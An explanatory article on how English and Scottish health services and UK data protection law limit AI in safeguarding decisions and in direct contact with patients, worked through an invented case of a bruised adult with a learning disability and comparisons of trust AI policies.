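# Rules that bar AI from safeguarding decisions and from contacting patients directly

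## Safeguarding, patient contact and the kinds of AI involved

Some health services bar artificial intelligence (AI) from making safeguarding decisions and from contacting patients directly. Most of the written policies come from the United Kingdom. Safeguarding means protecting children, and adults with care needs, from abuse and neglect. Under these rules, a person must judge whether someone is suffering abuse and what to do about it. Direct contact means any message, call or conversation that reaches a patient from an AI system without a member of staff checking it first. Safeguarding and direct contact overlap because a patient who is typing or talking to software may mention being hurt at home.

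*What is safeguarding?*, from the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), an advisory body, reproduces the official definition of safeguarding for adults in England, which begins with "protecting an adult's right to live in safety, free from abuse and neglect". The definition also requires regard for the adult's own views, wishes, feelings and beliefs, which causes much of the difficulty. The Local Government Association's *Safeguarding roles and responsibilities*, a guide for non-specialists, gives the example of an older person whose son or daughter steals from them. The parent may want the stealing to stop but not want to lose their child. Child safeguarding runs under separate law, with a test of "significant harm", but follows much the same steps.

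### The bruising case

In an invented case, a nurse at an NHS trust's clinic is taking the blood pressure of a man in his thirties who has a learning disability. He lives with his aunt, who has come with him. When he rolls up his sleeve, the nurse sees several bruises on his upper arm, some yellow and some fresh. She asks how he got them. He looks at his aunt, who answers that he is always bumping into things.

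Even noticing signs of abuse takes judgement. The bruises could come from a fall, from a blood-thinning medicine, from an aunt who struggles to lift him out of the bath, or from someone gripping his arm in anger. The nurse has to decide whether to ask more about them. The *Care and support statutory guidance*, the government's manual on adult social care, says every worker in contact with adults at risk should watch for such signs. It singles out primary care staff, who may be the only professionals an adult meets. The Local Government Association adds that some people see nobody except the person abusing them, so a worker may have only a brief chance to find out.

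The nurse then records where the bruises are, what colour they are, what the man and his aunt each said, and who was in the room. She doesn't decide about protection at this point, but everyone who handles the case afterwards works from her note. If she writes "bruising, patient clumsy", she has recorded the aunt's explanation as a finding.

The worker then makes a safeguarding decision in the full sense, which is whether the situation amounts to a "safeguarding concern", the term for suspected abuse or neglect that someone reports to the local authority. According to Hampshire Safeguarding Adults Board's *Quick Guide 1 Working with Definitions*, it does if there is reasonable cause to suspect that the adult has care and support needs and the worker believes that the adult is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect. The worker doesn't need proof, and doesn't have to decide alone. NHS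 England's *Safeguarding accountability and assurance framework* (2026) requires every provider of NHS care to have a named lead for adult safeguarding, and a named nurse and a named doctor for children. Each integrated care board, the body that plans and pays for health services in an area, also employs safeguarding specialists.

The nurse must also decide whom to tell. This is usually the local authority, meaning the council responsible for social care, and also the police if she suspects a crime. Under the statutory guidance, no professional should assume that someone else will pass the information on. The nurse should ask the man for his consent, preferably out of his aunt's hearing, and should start by assuming that he can make his own decisions. The Local Government Association advises that she can still raise the concern if he refuses.

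The council now applies a stricter test than hers. Section 42 of the *Care Act 2014* obliges it to act where it has reasonable cause to suspect three things together:

- the adult has needs for care and support;
- he is experiencing, or is at risk of, abuse or neglect;
- because of those needs he cannot protect himself.

If the test is met, the council must make whatever enquiries it thinks necessary, or have someone else make them. An enquiry can be anything from a conversation to a formal investigation by several organisations, as the Nuffield Trust's *Cause for alarm* describes. In the bruising case, a social worker might see the man without his aunt and ask a doctor whether his medicines could explain the bruises. If he would have substantial difficulty taking part in the enquiry and has no one suitable to support him, the council must arrange an independent advocate.

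In the last step, the council decides whether anything should be done to protect him, and if so, what and by whom. If the aunt has been hurting him by accident because she cannot manage the lifting, the answer may be training, paid help and someone checking on them both. If somebody has assaulted him, the police may investigate while the council and the clinic see to his immediate safety. Either way, he may want to go on living with his aunt, and the people deciding have to weigh that.

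The nurse decides whether to worry, whether her worry amounts to a concern and whom to tell. The council decides whether the legal test is met, how to enquire and how to protect the patient. Other countries divide the work differently. In the United States, state or county protective services agencies take the reports, and most states legally require health workers to make them.

The official statistics in *Safeguarding adults, England, 2024 to 2025* record 640,240 concerns, up 4.0 per cent in a year, and 185,270 new section 42 enquiries. That is roughly 29 enquiries for every 100 concerns, though the ratio is inexact because several concerns can lead to one enquiry. Most concerns go no further because somebody judges that the legal test is not met. The bruising case happened in a typical setting, as the person's own home was the most common location of risk in the enquiries that ended that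 year (51.9 per cent). The type of risk is less typical, since the largest category was neglect and acts of omission (40.8 per cent of risks), and neglect often leaves no sign as plain as a bruise.

The guidance behind these rules may soon change. The Ann Craft Trust, a safeguarding charity, reported in its *Safeguarding Adults Bulletin July 2026 Issue 136* that a new National Safeguarding Adults Board is working on an update.

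### What counts as AI

In December 2025 someone sent Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust a freedom of information request about its use of AI. The trust's reply, *FOI/2025/26/328*, mentions chatbots in its sexual health service and adds that "this is not AI driven". The trust also said that it did not use AI or algorithmic systems to support decisions, and that its AI policy was close to ratification.

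A sexual health service is one of the likelier places for a patient to bring up coercion or assault. Whether a rule against AI contacting patients would apply to the service's chatbot depends on the definition of AI, and official bodies disagree about that. In its guidance for general practice, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care services in England, uses the term AI only for tools that learn from data and may give different outputs for similar inputs. It excludes software that follows fixed rules and returns the same result every time. *AI and mental healthcare* (Gardiner and Mutebi, 2025), a briefing for the UK Parliament, lists "rule-based AI" as a type of AI. *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026), a guide from NHS Providers, a membership body for NHS trusts, also includes it, under the name "deterministic AI".

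If the trust's chatbot follows a script, the trust's answer is correct under the inspector's definition of AI but wrong under Parliament's. A patient using the chatbot would notice no difference. CQC partly avoids this problem by applying its guidance to other digital tools as well as AI, but a policy that bars "AI" without defining it leaves staff to guess which tools are barred.

It is more useful to ask how a given system works. Fixed-rule software applies conditions that people wrote in advance. It can alert the safeguarding lead when the nurse ticks "unexplained injury" on an electronic form, and it will do so every time anyone ticks that box. Gardiner and Mutebi describe these systems as more predictable and transparent, but less adaptable, than those that learn from data.

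A predictive risk model uses past records to estimate how likely an event is, such as a child being taken into care. Its developers use many old cases with known outcomes to find which recorded facts tended to go with the event, then run the model on new cases. For the man with the bruises, such a model might combine missed appointments, emergency department visits and earlier concerns into one score. The bruises would affect the score only if someone had entered them in a form the model can use.

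Generative AI produces text, speech or images after training on very large amounts of existing material. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. One of these could turn the nurse's notes into a draft referral to the council. An ambient scribe uses the same technology more narrowly, to transcribe a consultation and draft the written record. NHS Providers sees a particular benefit in mental health, where assessments are long and take longer to write up. In the clinic, a scribe working from sound alone would capture the aunt's remark about bumping into things but miss what may be the most important detail, the man's glance at her before she spoke.

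An AI agent is a generative system that can also take actions over several steps, such as sending messages or changing records. An agent with access to the clinic's systems could read the nurse's note, find the council's referral form, fill it in and submit it. It would go from drafting the referral to telling the council without pausing, unless whoever set it up had built in a stop.

### Decision support and autonomous decisions

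The same AI system can be used to support decisions or to make them. In decision support, a professional receives the AI output and then makes the decision. An autonomous decision takes effect without a person considering the case. The distinction depends on where the output goes and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. NHS Providers gives the example of a referral tool that sends every patient who scores above 15 on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, to a specialist service. The tool does not account for patients whose high score reflects a long-standing condition that is already being treated. It applies a very simple rule, yet its decisions are autonomous. A large language model that summarises a patient's history for a nurse is far more complex but does not make the decision, although its summary may well influence the nurse.

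A ban on AI making safeguarding decisions is hard to apply when the AI's output leads to no action. Suppose a predictive model ranks the concerns in a council's queue and staff have time to open only the top half. On paper this is decision support, because a social worker makes every identifiable decision, but the ranking determines which concerns go unopened. An alert that appears only above a certain score has the same effect, because the nurse gets no prompt about patients who score below it. CQC expects general practices to show that AI supports human oversight and does not replace it. A practice could show this for every case a clinician opened but still be unable to show it for the cases nobody opened.

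### Degrees of patient contact

Contact with patients runs from the trivial to the intimate. The order below is rough, and individual products vary.

| Form of contact | What the patient can put in | Where the words come from | Staff check before it reaches the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Nothing, or a yes or no | A template | No, though someone approved the template |
| Rule-based chatbot | Menu choices or keywords | A script | No, though someone approved the script |
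| Staff-checked letter | Nothing | A generative AI draft | Yes |
| Symptom triage | Answers about symptoms | Fixed rules or a trained model | Depends on the service |
| Follow-up call | Free speech | A script, generative AI or a mixture | No |
| Therapeutic conversation | Anything, perhaps over weeks | Mostly generative AI | No |

The staff-checked letter is not direct contact, because a person reads each one before it is sent. This holds even though the model that drafted it may be far more advanced than the chatbot in the row above. The reminder is a good test of any definition of AI. If the definition includes fixed rules, a ban on unchecked AI contact forbids automatic appointment texts, which hardly anyone would want. If it excludes them, the ban does not cover scripted chatbots, including one for sexual health.

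Symptom triage involves both patient contact and a decision about care. The tools that CQC describes take a patient through an online questionnaire and direct them to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, physiotherapy or self-care. A patient directed to self-care may never speak to anyone. Other tools make much narrower decisions. Limbic Access, a self-referral assistant that NHS Providers cites, uses a model to choose which of six anxiety questionnaires a person should fill in.

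When an AI voice system rings a patient after treatment to ask how they are, the patient can say things that nobody planned for. The man with the bruises could answer a routine question about his arm by mentioning that his aunt grabs it. Therapeutic conversation actively invites such remarks. The NHS Providers guide lists AI-powered virtual therapy among the uses that may already exist in mental health services, but far more of these conversations take place outside the NHS. The guide reports that 37 per cent of adults say they have turned to a chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing, and that 66 per cent of those adults used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. A trust's policy on patient contact does not cover those conversations, even when they involve the trust's own patients.

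## What health service policies forbid and how they enforce it

An AI policy binds the organisation that issues it, along with its staff and contractors. Most bans in English health service policies do not apply if a committee gives approval, a member of staff carries out a check or staff use a different tool. The bans with no exception mainly protect data and identities. NENC ICB's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and approval Policy* (2026), which covers the integrated care board for North East and North Cumbria, bans staff outright from uploading patient data to ChatGPT or similar services and from using any AI model that can impersonate a member of staff. The second ban would rule out an automated caller with the voice of a patient's own nurse. The board's rules on advising patients, writing to them and deciding who gets a service are much less strict.

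### One list in four versions

NENC ICB first issued its policy in April 2025 and reissued it in June 2026 with the comment "no changes required". The policy contains a list of "restricted practices", which are "highly discouraged without ethical approval". They include:

- giving a patient clinical advice through an automated chatbot, which the board classes as "cognitive behavioural manipulation";
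- using AI to decide the right of access to any NHS service;
- using generative AI to engage with patients "without physical oversight";
- passing on critical medical information, or recommending care, without oversight by a trained medical professional.

Staff may do all of these things with approval. As worded, the policy strongly discourages doing them without approval but does not ban it. A manager would therefore have a weaker case for disciplining someone over a "discouraged" practice than the word "restricted" suggests.

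Other clauses in the same document are stricter. AI in clinical systems "can only be used as a decision support tool", and nobody may design or use it to replace a clinician's expertise. All AI models must have human oversight in decision-making. Staff who want to know whether a chatbot may advise patients therefore find two answers. The list of restricted practices directs them to seek ethical approval, while the clinical clause seems to forbid the chatbot outright if it does a clinician's job.

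Another gap in the clause on engaging with patients lets AI contact some of them directly. The clause's example of bad practice is a letter that ChatGPT wrote alone and that was sent without anyone checking either the letter or a sample of the batch. Checking a sample is therefore enough, so patients outside the sample receive letters that no member of staff has read.

The policy specifies a "statically significant" sample, presumably meaning "statistically significant", but gives no sample size. Statistical significance describes the result of a test and does not determine how many letters to check. If staff randomly check 100 letters from a hypothetical batch of 1,000, five of which contain a serious error, they will miss all five errors about 59 per cent of the time. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how often a system makes common mistakes, but it is poor at catching rare ones,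 which can be grave in safeguarding. One example would be a letter that mentions what the man with the bruises told the nurse and is sent to the house he shares with his aunt.

Somerset NHS Foundation Trust has almost the same list. Its *Approval & Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Mayne, 2025) uses the same phrase, "highly discouraged without ethical approval", and the same example of the unchecked letter. But Somerset's clause on engaging with patients covers any form of AI, while the northern board's covers only generative AI. A predictive model that sent patients fixed messages based on their risk scores would fall under Somerset's clause but might not fall under the northern board's.

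The integrated care board for Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire rewords the list as "safety principles" in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Borman and Gane, 2026). The principles vary in strength, with some beginning with "avoiding" and others with "prohibiting". The board describes the policy as turning ethical principles into "concrete, enforceable rules", but the principles that begin with "avoiding" seem hard to enforce.

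The strictest version is the undated *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* of CSH Surrey, a provider of community health services. It covers the same topics in the same order as the Bristol appendix, but mostly uses "must not". Trained staff must review and authorise automated communications to patients before release. AI must not make final decisions without human involvement, and trained staff must review and approve all decisions that affect individuals.

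| Policy | Chatbots that advise patients | Messages to patients | Access to services |
|---|---|---|---|
| NENC ICB | Highly discouraged without ethical approval | The same, for generative AI; checking a sample is enough | Highly discouraged without ethical approval |
| Mayne, for Somerset | Highly discouraged without ethical approval | The same, for any AI; checking a sample is enough | Highly discouraged without ethical approval |
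| Borman and Gane, for Bristol | Avoid for vulnerable people without human oversight | Avoid without human review if personal, sensitive or confidential | Prohibited |
| CSH Surrey | Prohibited for vulnerable people without human oversight | Trained staff must authorise before release | Prohibited as the sole mechanism |

No policy is the strictest on every point. The Bristol board prohibits AI from deciding access to services, whereas CSH Surrey prohibits only using AI as the sole means of deciding it, so an AI score could still strongly influence the decision there.

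The list shared by the four policies is better evidence of borrowing than of independent judgement. Borman and Gane name Somerset's 2024 policy among their references, and the northern board's list matches Somerset's almost word for word. The differences in strength between the policies matter more, because someone had to edit the text to produce them.

### Bans that approval can lift

For ethical approval to be useful, staff need to know who gives it and on what grounds. At NENC ICB, a research and data subcommittee makes the final decision on AI and may refuse a model, but the policy does not set out the grounds for approving a restricted practice.

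Mayne is much more specific. At Somerset, AI can only support decisions unless it meets a long list of conditions. They include:

- approval by the trust's ethical committee;
- certification in Class 3, the highest risk class, from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in the UK;
- a supplier that takes legal responsibility for any failings, misdiagnosis or harm, and has the money or insurance to pay for it;
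- leaflets that explain the model, so that patients can give informed consent;
- a named clinical safety officer at both the trust and the supplier;
- a plan for going back to the old way of working if the system stops;
- regular audits.

The trust gives "virtual nursing systems" as an example of what it expects in Class 3, so it has at least considered AI that deals with patients on its own. The condition on legal responsibility may be the hardest to meet. The trust notes elsewhere in the policy that suppliers' terms of service will require human intervention for any AI product. A supplier of an unsupervised system would have to drop that term and accept the liability it had avoided. For now, Somerset's route to approval probably works much like a ban, although suppliers can at least see what conditions they would have to meet.

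East London NHS Foundation Trust, which provides mental health and community services, forbids staff in its user guide to use generative AI with patient, staff or commercial data without approval from the trust's Digital Solutions Board (ELFT, 2026). Almost any safeguarding use needs patient data, so the rule would bar a nurse from pasting her note about the bruises into a chatbot. She could still ask a general question, such as what pattern of bruising suggests a grip, even though the answer might sway her more.

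### Bans that a check by staff satisfies

Several policies let AI produce anything as long as a person reviews it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Underwood and Beech, 2026), written for the hospital trust in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, requires human review of AI outputs and "substantial involvement from an appropriately qualified human" in any decision. NENC ICB requires the same in nearly the same words.

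If a person must approve every AI output before it takes effect, AI can draft and suggest but cannot make decisions or contact patients on its own. How much protection this rule gives depends on what counts as a review. "Substantial involvement" excludes a clinician who clicks "approve" without reading, but the policy sets no minimum review time and does not require the reviewer to check the patient's record as well as the AI's summary.

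"Oversight" is looser still. It could mean that a nurse reads each message before it goes out, watches several live chats and can step in, or looks through a few transcripts at the end of the week. CSH Surrey's clause on chatbots requires "appropriate human oversight" when they advise vulnerable people, which a nurse watching live chats could arguably provide. Its clause on messages requires trained staff to authorise automated communications before release. Read literally, this second clause forbids the live chatbots that the first allows, because a chatbot's reply is an automated communication and no live chatbot can wait for authorisation before each reply.

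The same clause probably does not cover appointment reminders, even though nobody authorises each one, because the policy separates AI from rule-based automation, which it describes as "not strictly AI". NENC ICB makes the same distinction. The exception would also cover a scripted chatbot, including one in a sexual health service.

### Bans on a single tool

Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in the north-west of England, bars staff from using two versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to inform or support clinical decisions, to care for patients directly or for anything else that needs clinical judgement. The ban, set out in the trust's interim guidance, *Embracing AI Responsibly*, therefore covers decision support as well as decisions made by AI. The two versions of Copilot are the only AI tools that the trust has approved for work, so for now the ban covers most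 of what staff could lawfully use. It does not cover clinical products that the trust might approve later, and staff who want one can contact the Digital Clinical Team.

If a generative AI tool is not an approved medical device, Mayne also bars staff from using it to remove clinical judgement or to interact directly with a patient in a way that could influence the patient's care. For example, staff may use Copilot to help with a generic care plan that a clinician then adapts for each patient, but not to create a plan for a particular patient, choose a treatment or decide whether someone is ready for discharge.

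The national rules on Copilot agents are the strictest in this group. NHS organisations share an email and office platform called NHS.net Connect, on which staff can build agents that answer questions, look things up and automate tasks. The *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) limits these agents to administrative and business work. It forbids any clinical activity, including support for clinical decisions, and does not allow agents to process patient data or clinical records. These rules apply even if a clinician checks the output. The nurse could ask an agent how to contact the trust's safeguarding lead, but not whether the bruises warrant a call.

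Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber NHS Foundation Trust provides mental health and community services. Its policy, issued in February 2026, allows clinicians to consider publicly available AI as a support, but they must not use it to make clinical decisions, determine diagnosis or treatment, process identifiable patient data or replace professional judgement. The trust gives the example of a clinician asking Copilot which exercises best help patients on olanzapine, an antipsychotic medicine, to lose weight. This is acceptable if the clinician checks the sources, but asking for a weight-loss plan for a named patient is not.

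Yet the same policy has a table of what generative AI could do in healthcare, and two of its entries describe AI talking to patients. One is a "personalised avatar clinician to deliver non-urgent medical advice", and the other is a chat service through which patients "interact with records and advice".

RDaSH does not authorise either of these. The table is in a part of the policy about developing AI products, and any product would still need to go through procurement and a data protection assessment. The ban on clinical decisions covers public tools, so a purpose-built avatar would not break it. But the policy also requires a human to review AI outputs when the trust buys and introduces a product. If that means reading each answer before the patient sees it, an avatar that replies in real time cannot comply. The trust may have a looser kind of review in mind, or it may not have compared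 the table with the rule.

### How the policies reach safeguarding

The policies cover patient contact in far more detail than safeguarding. The AI policies of NENC ICB, CSH Surrey, RDaSH and Mersey Care do not mention safeguarding decisions, nor do Mayne's policy for Somerset and Borman and Gane's for Bristol. In these six, safeguarding comes under general rules written for other purposes. General practices, hospices, and Welsh and Scottish health boards may have AI policies that do mention safeguarding decisions.

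The most common of those rules concerns clinical judgement. It fits well enough when the nurse considers whether a fall could have caused the bruises, but less well when she decides whether to tell the council, which is a judgement about someone's safety at home. A receptionist who overhears a threat in the waiting room has to make that judgement too, and nobody would call hers clinical. If she asked an AI tool whether to report the threat, a ban on "clinical decisions" might not apply, although a ban on entering patient data might.

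CSH Surrey's rule comes closest to covering the whole process because it applies to all decisions that affect individuals. But it bars AI only from making "final decisions", so it doesn't cover software that just ranks concerns.

The *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers Copilot agents, also bars staff from using any output about a person for a purpose that could have a "legal or material impact" on that person. Reporting an aunt to the council on suspicion of assault plainly could have such an impact on both her and her nephew. The clause covers non-clinical decisions as well as clinical ones, so it would apply to the receptionist as well as the nurse, but only when they use agents on the shared platform.

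NENC ICB forbids AI transcription of meetings that discuss confidential information, patient treatment or care plans. Most meetings about a suspected abuse case would involve at least one of these, so a human would have to take the minutes. This rule may therefore affect safeguarding work more often than any of the rules above.

These policies cannot bind the council that receives the nurse's report, and the council follows its own rules on AI. An NHS trust could forbid AI throughout its safeguarding work and still send the case to a council that uses a model to sort its queue.

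Because there is no specific clause on safeguarding decisions, staff have to work out for themselves whether "clinical judgement" or "decisions impacting individuals" covers a given task. A policy that named safeguarding decisions could distinguish between looking up the referral form, drafting the referral and deciding to send it.

### Instructions and technical blocks

Most of these bans are instructions, which depend on staff knowing the rule, remembering it on a busy shift and seeing that it applies. A breach goes uncorrected until somebody notices it. With a technical block, an administrator switches the function off, so staff cannot use it even if they don't know the rule.

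The *Microsoft Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* combines the two. Three functions of Copilot agents are "blocked by default" across the shared platform:

- autonomous triggers, which let an agent start work by itself when something happens, such as an email arriving;
- the Direct Line channel, through which an outside website or app can pass messages to an agent;
- connectors to language models outside the platform.

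Suppose a clinic wanted an agent to answer patients' emails overnight. With triggers off, an incoming email cannot start the agent. The clinic also cannot connect the agent to a chat window on its website through Direct Line, because that channel is off. Someone has to open the agent and type a question, which puts a person between the software and the patient.

That person may provide little oversight, because neither block prevents her from pasting the agent's answer into an email unread. An administrator can also switch off a channel, but cannot use the settings to block questions about bruises while allowing questions about annual leave. Even on a platform with strong technical controls, the ban on clinical use therefore remains an instruction that the settings cannot enforce.

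Some controls depend on staff. Copilot agents cannot read files labelled "Official Sensitive", but staff apply those labels by hand. The policy warns that agents may expose sensitive material that nobody has labelled.

The blocks are also only defaults. A nurse cannot get past them, but her organisation can request changes to its settings after assessing the risks itself. The policy strongly recommends that the organisation first speak to its own security, clinical safety and information governance teams.

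A block on one platform doesn't stop staff from using AI on their own phones. Mayne tries to prevent this with two measures. Where the trust has a commercially protected AI tool, its IT department should block the unprotected public equivalents, and staff must not use a personal device to get round the restrictions. The block is technical, but the rule on personal devices is another instruction, and the trust has no obvious way of checking a personal phone.

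### Checks and penalties

CSH Surrey threatens the heaviest penalties for breaking its rules on prohibited and restricted uses. Individuals could face disciplinary action, personal fines, loss of professional registration and criminal prosecution, and the organisation could also be prosecuted. The provider itself controls only the disciplinary action. A professional regulator decides on registration, and the courts deal with prosecution.

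The same document has "no audits / quality assurance activities" and no associated training. Instead, the provider screens proposals for new AI, checks staff internet use for unapproved tools and monitors incident reports. This might well catch a nurse who opens ChatGPT at work, but is less likely to catch an approved product that starts sending patients messages nobody has read, unless someone reports a problem.

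At NENC ICB, the information governance team monitors the policy through spot-checks and audits, and staff who fail to comply may face disciplinary action. The board has decided that the policy needs no specific training. At RDaSH, the director of health informatics reports on the policy's content at least once a year. The RDaSH policy has no disciplinary clause, though the trust's ordinary staff rules presumably still apply.

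Somerset has the most detailed timetable. Mayne provides for quarterly reports on whether AI systems are on the trust's register, and a yearly audit of clinical AI. That audit checks whether each system has a disclaimer saying it only supports decisions, or a certificate that exempts it, so an auditor could pass every system without finding out whether any clinician had disagreed with one.

The policies also try to settle who is liable when a rule is broken. In one of Mayne's examples, a staff member accepts an AI diagnosis without reviewing it and misses something that harms the patient. The trust holds that person liable because the supplier's terms and the trust's policy both required a review. NENC ICB allocates liability in the same way. This gives staff a strong reason to review outputs, or at least to record a review.

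Penalising someone also requires showing that they knew the rule. Borman and Gane record in a checklist that the Bristol board will not keep an audit trail of which staff have received its policy. They also record that the board did not seek legal advice on the policy or involve patients in preparing it.

### Local choice in England and principles in Scotland

English trusts and integrated care boards (ICBs) write these policies themselves, within data protection and medical device law. Even the national rules for Copilot agents leave each organisation to assess its own risks and add its own guidance. An ICB's policy covers its own employees and contractors, so a hospital in the North East follows its own trust's rules, not NENC ICB's.

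The same patient can therefore come under different rules at different services in one town. In Doncaster, Underwood and Beech allow hospital staff to use public AI tools for non-clinical purposes only. RDaSH, the mental health trust, lets its staff consider the same tools as a support in clinical practice, within limits.

The rules differ even for the same product. RDaSH permits staff to enter sensitive patient information into Copilot for clinical administration. Mersey Care forbids its staff to enter care record data from other systems, although it accepts that the tool keeps information secure within the NHS network. Borman and Gane bar all personal information from Copilot.

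Some of this variation may be deliberate, because a mental health trust holds different records from a body that mostly plans and pays for services, and may have more staff able to assess a tool. Other differences come down to a single word. Under NENC ICB's policy, all AI models "must" have human oversight in the decision-making process. The matching sentence in Mayne has "can", which is at least consistent with Somerset's route for AI that goes beyond decision support. There is no such explanation for the difference between "avoiding" and "prohibiting" in the Bristol appendix.

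Scotland has started with principles. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) is a letter that the interim head of NHS Scotland and two local government officials sent to the chief executives of health boards and councils on 17 August 2026. It states that AI should support professional judgement rather than replace it, with "appropriate human oversight" of decisions that affect people and services. None of the six messages that summarise the guidance forbids a particular use. They include that existing legal and professional duties still apply, that higher-risk uses need more scrutiny and that managing risk is a continuing task.

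The letter encourages every organisation to have a multidisciplinary group that oversees AI, to consider each system's risks from first proposal to retirement, and to hold early discussions with trade unions. It gives a health board plenty of guidance on how to decide whether to introduce a follow-up chatbot, but doesn't specify whether a nurse must read the chatbot's messages before patients receive them. When they wrote the letter, McLaughlin and colleagues were still working on a full framework, which may be more specific.

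One advantage of the Scottish guidance for safeguarding is that it covers both health and social care, so it applies to the nurse who reports a concern and to the council that receives it. The letter also acknowledges that several Scottish councils already use AI scribes to support their social workers, so AI may be drafting part of the council's record of a case.

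## What the law requires of human decision-makers and of AI that talks to patients

UK data protection law already forbids software from making most safeguarding decisions alone, because those decisions nearly always use health data. Public bodies may have a narrow exception. The same law puts far fewer limits on AI that contacts patients, but some US states have passed laws specifically about such contact.

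### Automated decisions and health data

Until February 2026, the main rule was Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection regulation that the UK kept when it left the EU. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision had a legal effect on them or affected them in a similarly significant way. It made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with its own safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

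The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The new articles lift the general prohibition for ordinary personal data, so software may now make a significant decision alone if the organisation tells the person about it and lets them make representations, contest it and have a human intervene.

The rules for health data are stricter. Under Article 22B, if a significant decision uses health data even in part, software may make it alone only in one of these situations:

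- the decision rests entirely on personal data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use for it;
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is a substantial public interest in using the data;
- the law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a substantial public interest in using the data.

*Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, describes the new rules as relaxing the restrictions on automated decisions. This helps health services little when they make decisions about patients, because the conditions on health data are nearly the same as they were under the old Article 22.

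Trusts usually rely on direct care as their legal ground for using patient records. According to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for patients and staff, this ground generally applies when AI informs a professional's decision about someone's treatment. Under Article 22B, direct care does not justify leaving the professional out, so a trust that wanted software to decide alone would need the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

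Some health service policies reissued in 2026 still cite Article 22. NHS England's guide also cited it in January 2026, when it was still the law. The outdated reference matters little in a rule about patients, because the conditions for health data hardly changed. It is more misleading in a rule about staff, where a manager who relied on the old article might look for an exception she no longer needs. NHS England lists automated rostering as an existing use of automated decisions.

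### A possible legal basis for automated safeguarding

Consent is a poor basis for an automated decision about the man with the bruises. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, covers automated decision-making (ADM) in its draft guidance *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026). The ICO says consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person must receive meaningful information about the system's logic and the likely consequences. The man might struggle to follow an explanation of a risk model, and he might not feel free to answer in front of his aunt. The council can't rely on a contract either, because it does not protect him under one.

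That leaves decisions that the law requires or authorises. In the ICO's view, the statute doesn't have to mention automated decisions. A general legal power may be enough if the organisation can show why automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. The *Data Protection Act 2018* also lists safeguarding among the conditions for a substantial public interest. A council could use both points to argue that its duty to look into suspected abuse authorises it to let software decide which concerns need an enquiry.

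The council would have to show that automation was proportionate, which looks difficult. Concerns recorded in England in 2024 to 2025 averaged about 80 a week for each of the 153 councils responsible for adult social care. Staff can read that many, even if not always as soon as they would like. A council with a long backlog might have a better case, particularly if concerns would otherwise go unread for a month.

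The safeguarding condition in the 2018 Act applies only where the organisation uses the data without consent because the person cannot give it, the organisation cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it, or asking for it would prejudice the person's protection. If someone could safely have asked the man in private, the council might not be able to rely on the condition.

The condition also covers an adult only if the organisation already has reasonable cause to suspect much the same three things as in the section 42 test. A model that searched all patients' records for people at risk would therefore use data about many adults before anyone had the required suspicion. However, the Act allows for protecting "a type of individual", which may loosen this requirement. The condition covers anyone under 18 without requiring such suspicion, so the law appears to leave more room for automated screening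 of children than of adults.

Another legal basis, under the 2025 Act, lets organisations use personal data for certain approved purposes, including safeguarding vulnerable people, without weighing their own interests against the person's. A charity could use this basis to pass on a worry about a client. But Article 22B bars organisations from using it for a significant decision that software makes alone.

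The ICO's reading could still change. The consultation on its draft guidance ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026). Under Article 22D, ministers can act more directly by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define particular cases as having, or not having, meaningful human involvement.

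### Meaningful human involvement

None of these restrictions applies if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The Act itself says only that anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, is more detailed. A human should review each decision and consider the relevant data. The reviewer should have the authority to change the result and the training to understand the system's limits. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record the review. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked.

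Some NHS policies allow staff to check only a sample of AI-written letters. The rules on automated decisions don't apply to a letter that only reports a clinician's decision. But if the software also made the decision, such as refusing a service, most patients would receive a decision that no human had reviewed, and checking a sample would not meet the ICO's test.

The same process can include both kinds of decision. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment, in which a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO doesn't regard that click as meaningful involvement. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the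 ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

If a council's social workers studied the top cases in a ranked queue of safeguarding concerns and closed the rest in bulk, the council would probably be using health data to make automated decisions on the closed cases. It would then need one of the grounds in Article 22B.

However, the ICO does not treat software as making a decision when it mechanically applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. An alert that appears whenever a nurse ticks "unexplained injury" probably falls outside the rules for the same reason. A predictive score falls within them, because the software evaluates the person. The referral tool that acts on a depression score above 15 is harder to classify, since a person set the threshold but the questionnaire evaluates the patient.

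The effect must also be significant. The ICO's factors include access to essential services and to medical interventions, and it warns that a decision may affect someone at risk far more than it would most people. Closing the man's case without an enquiry would very likely qualify.

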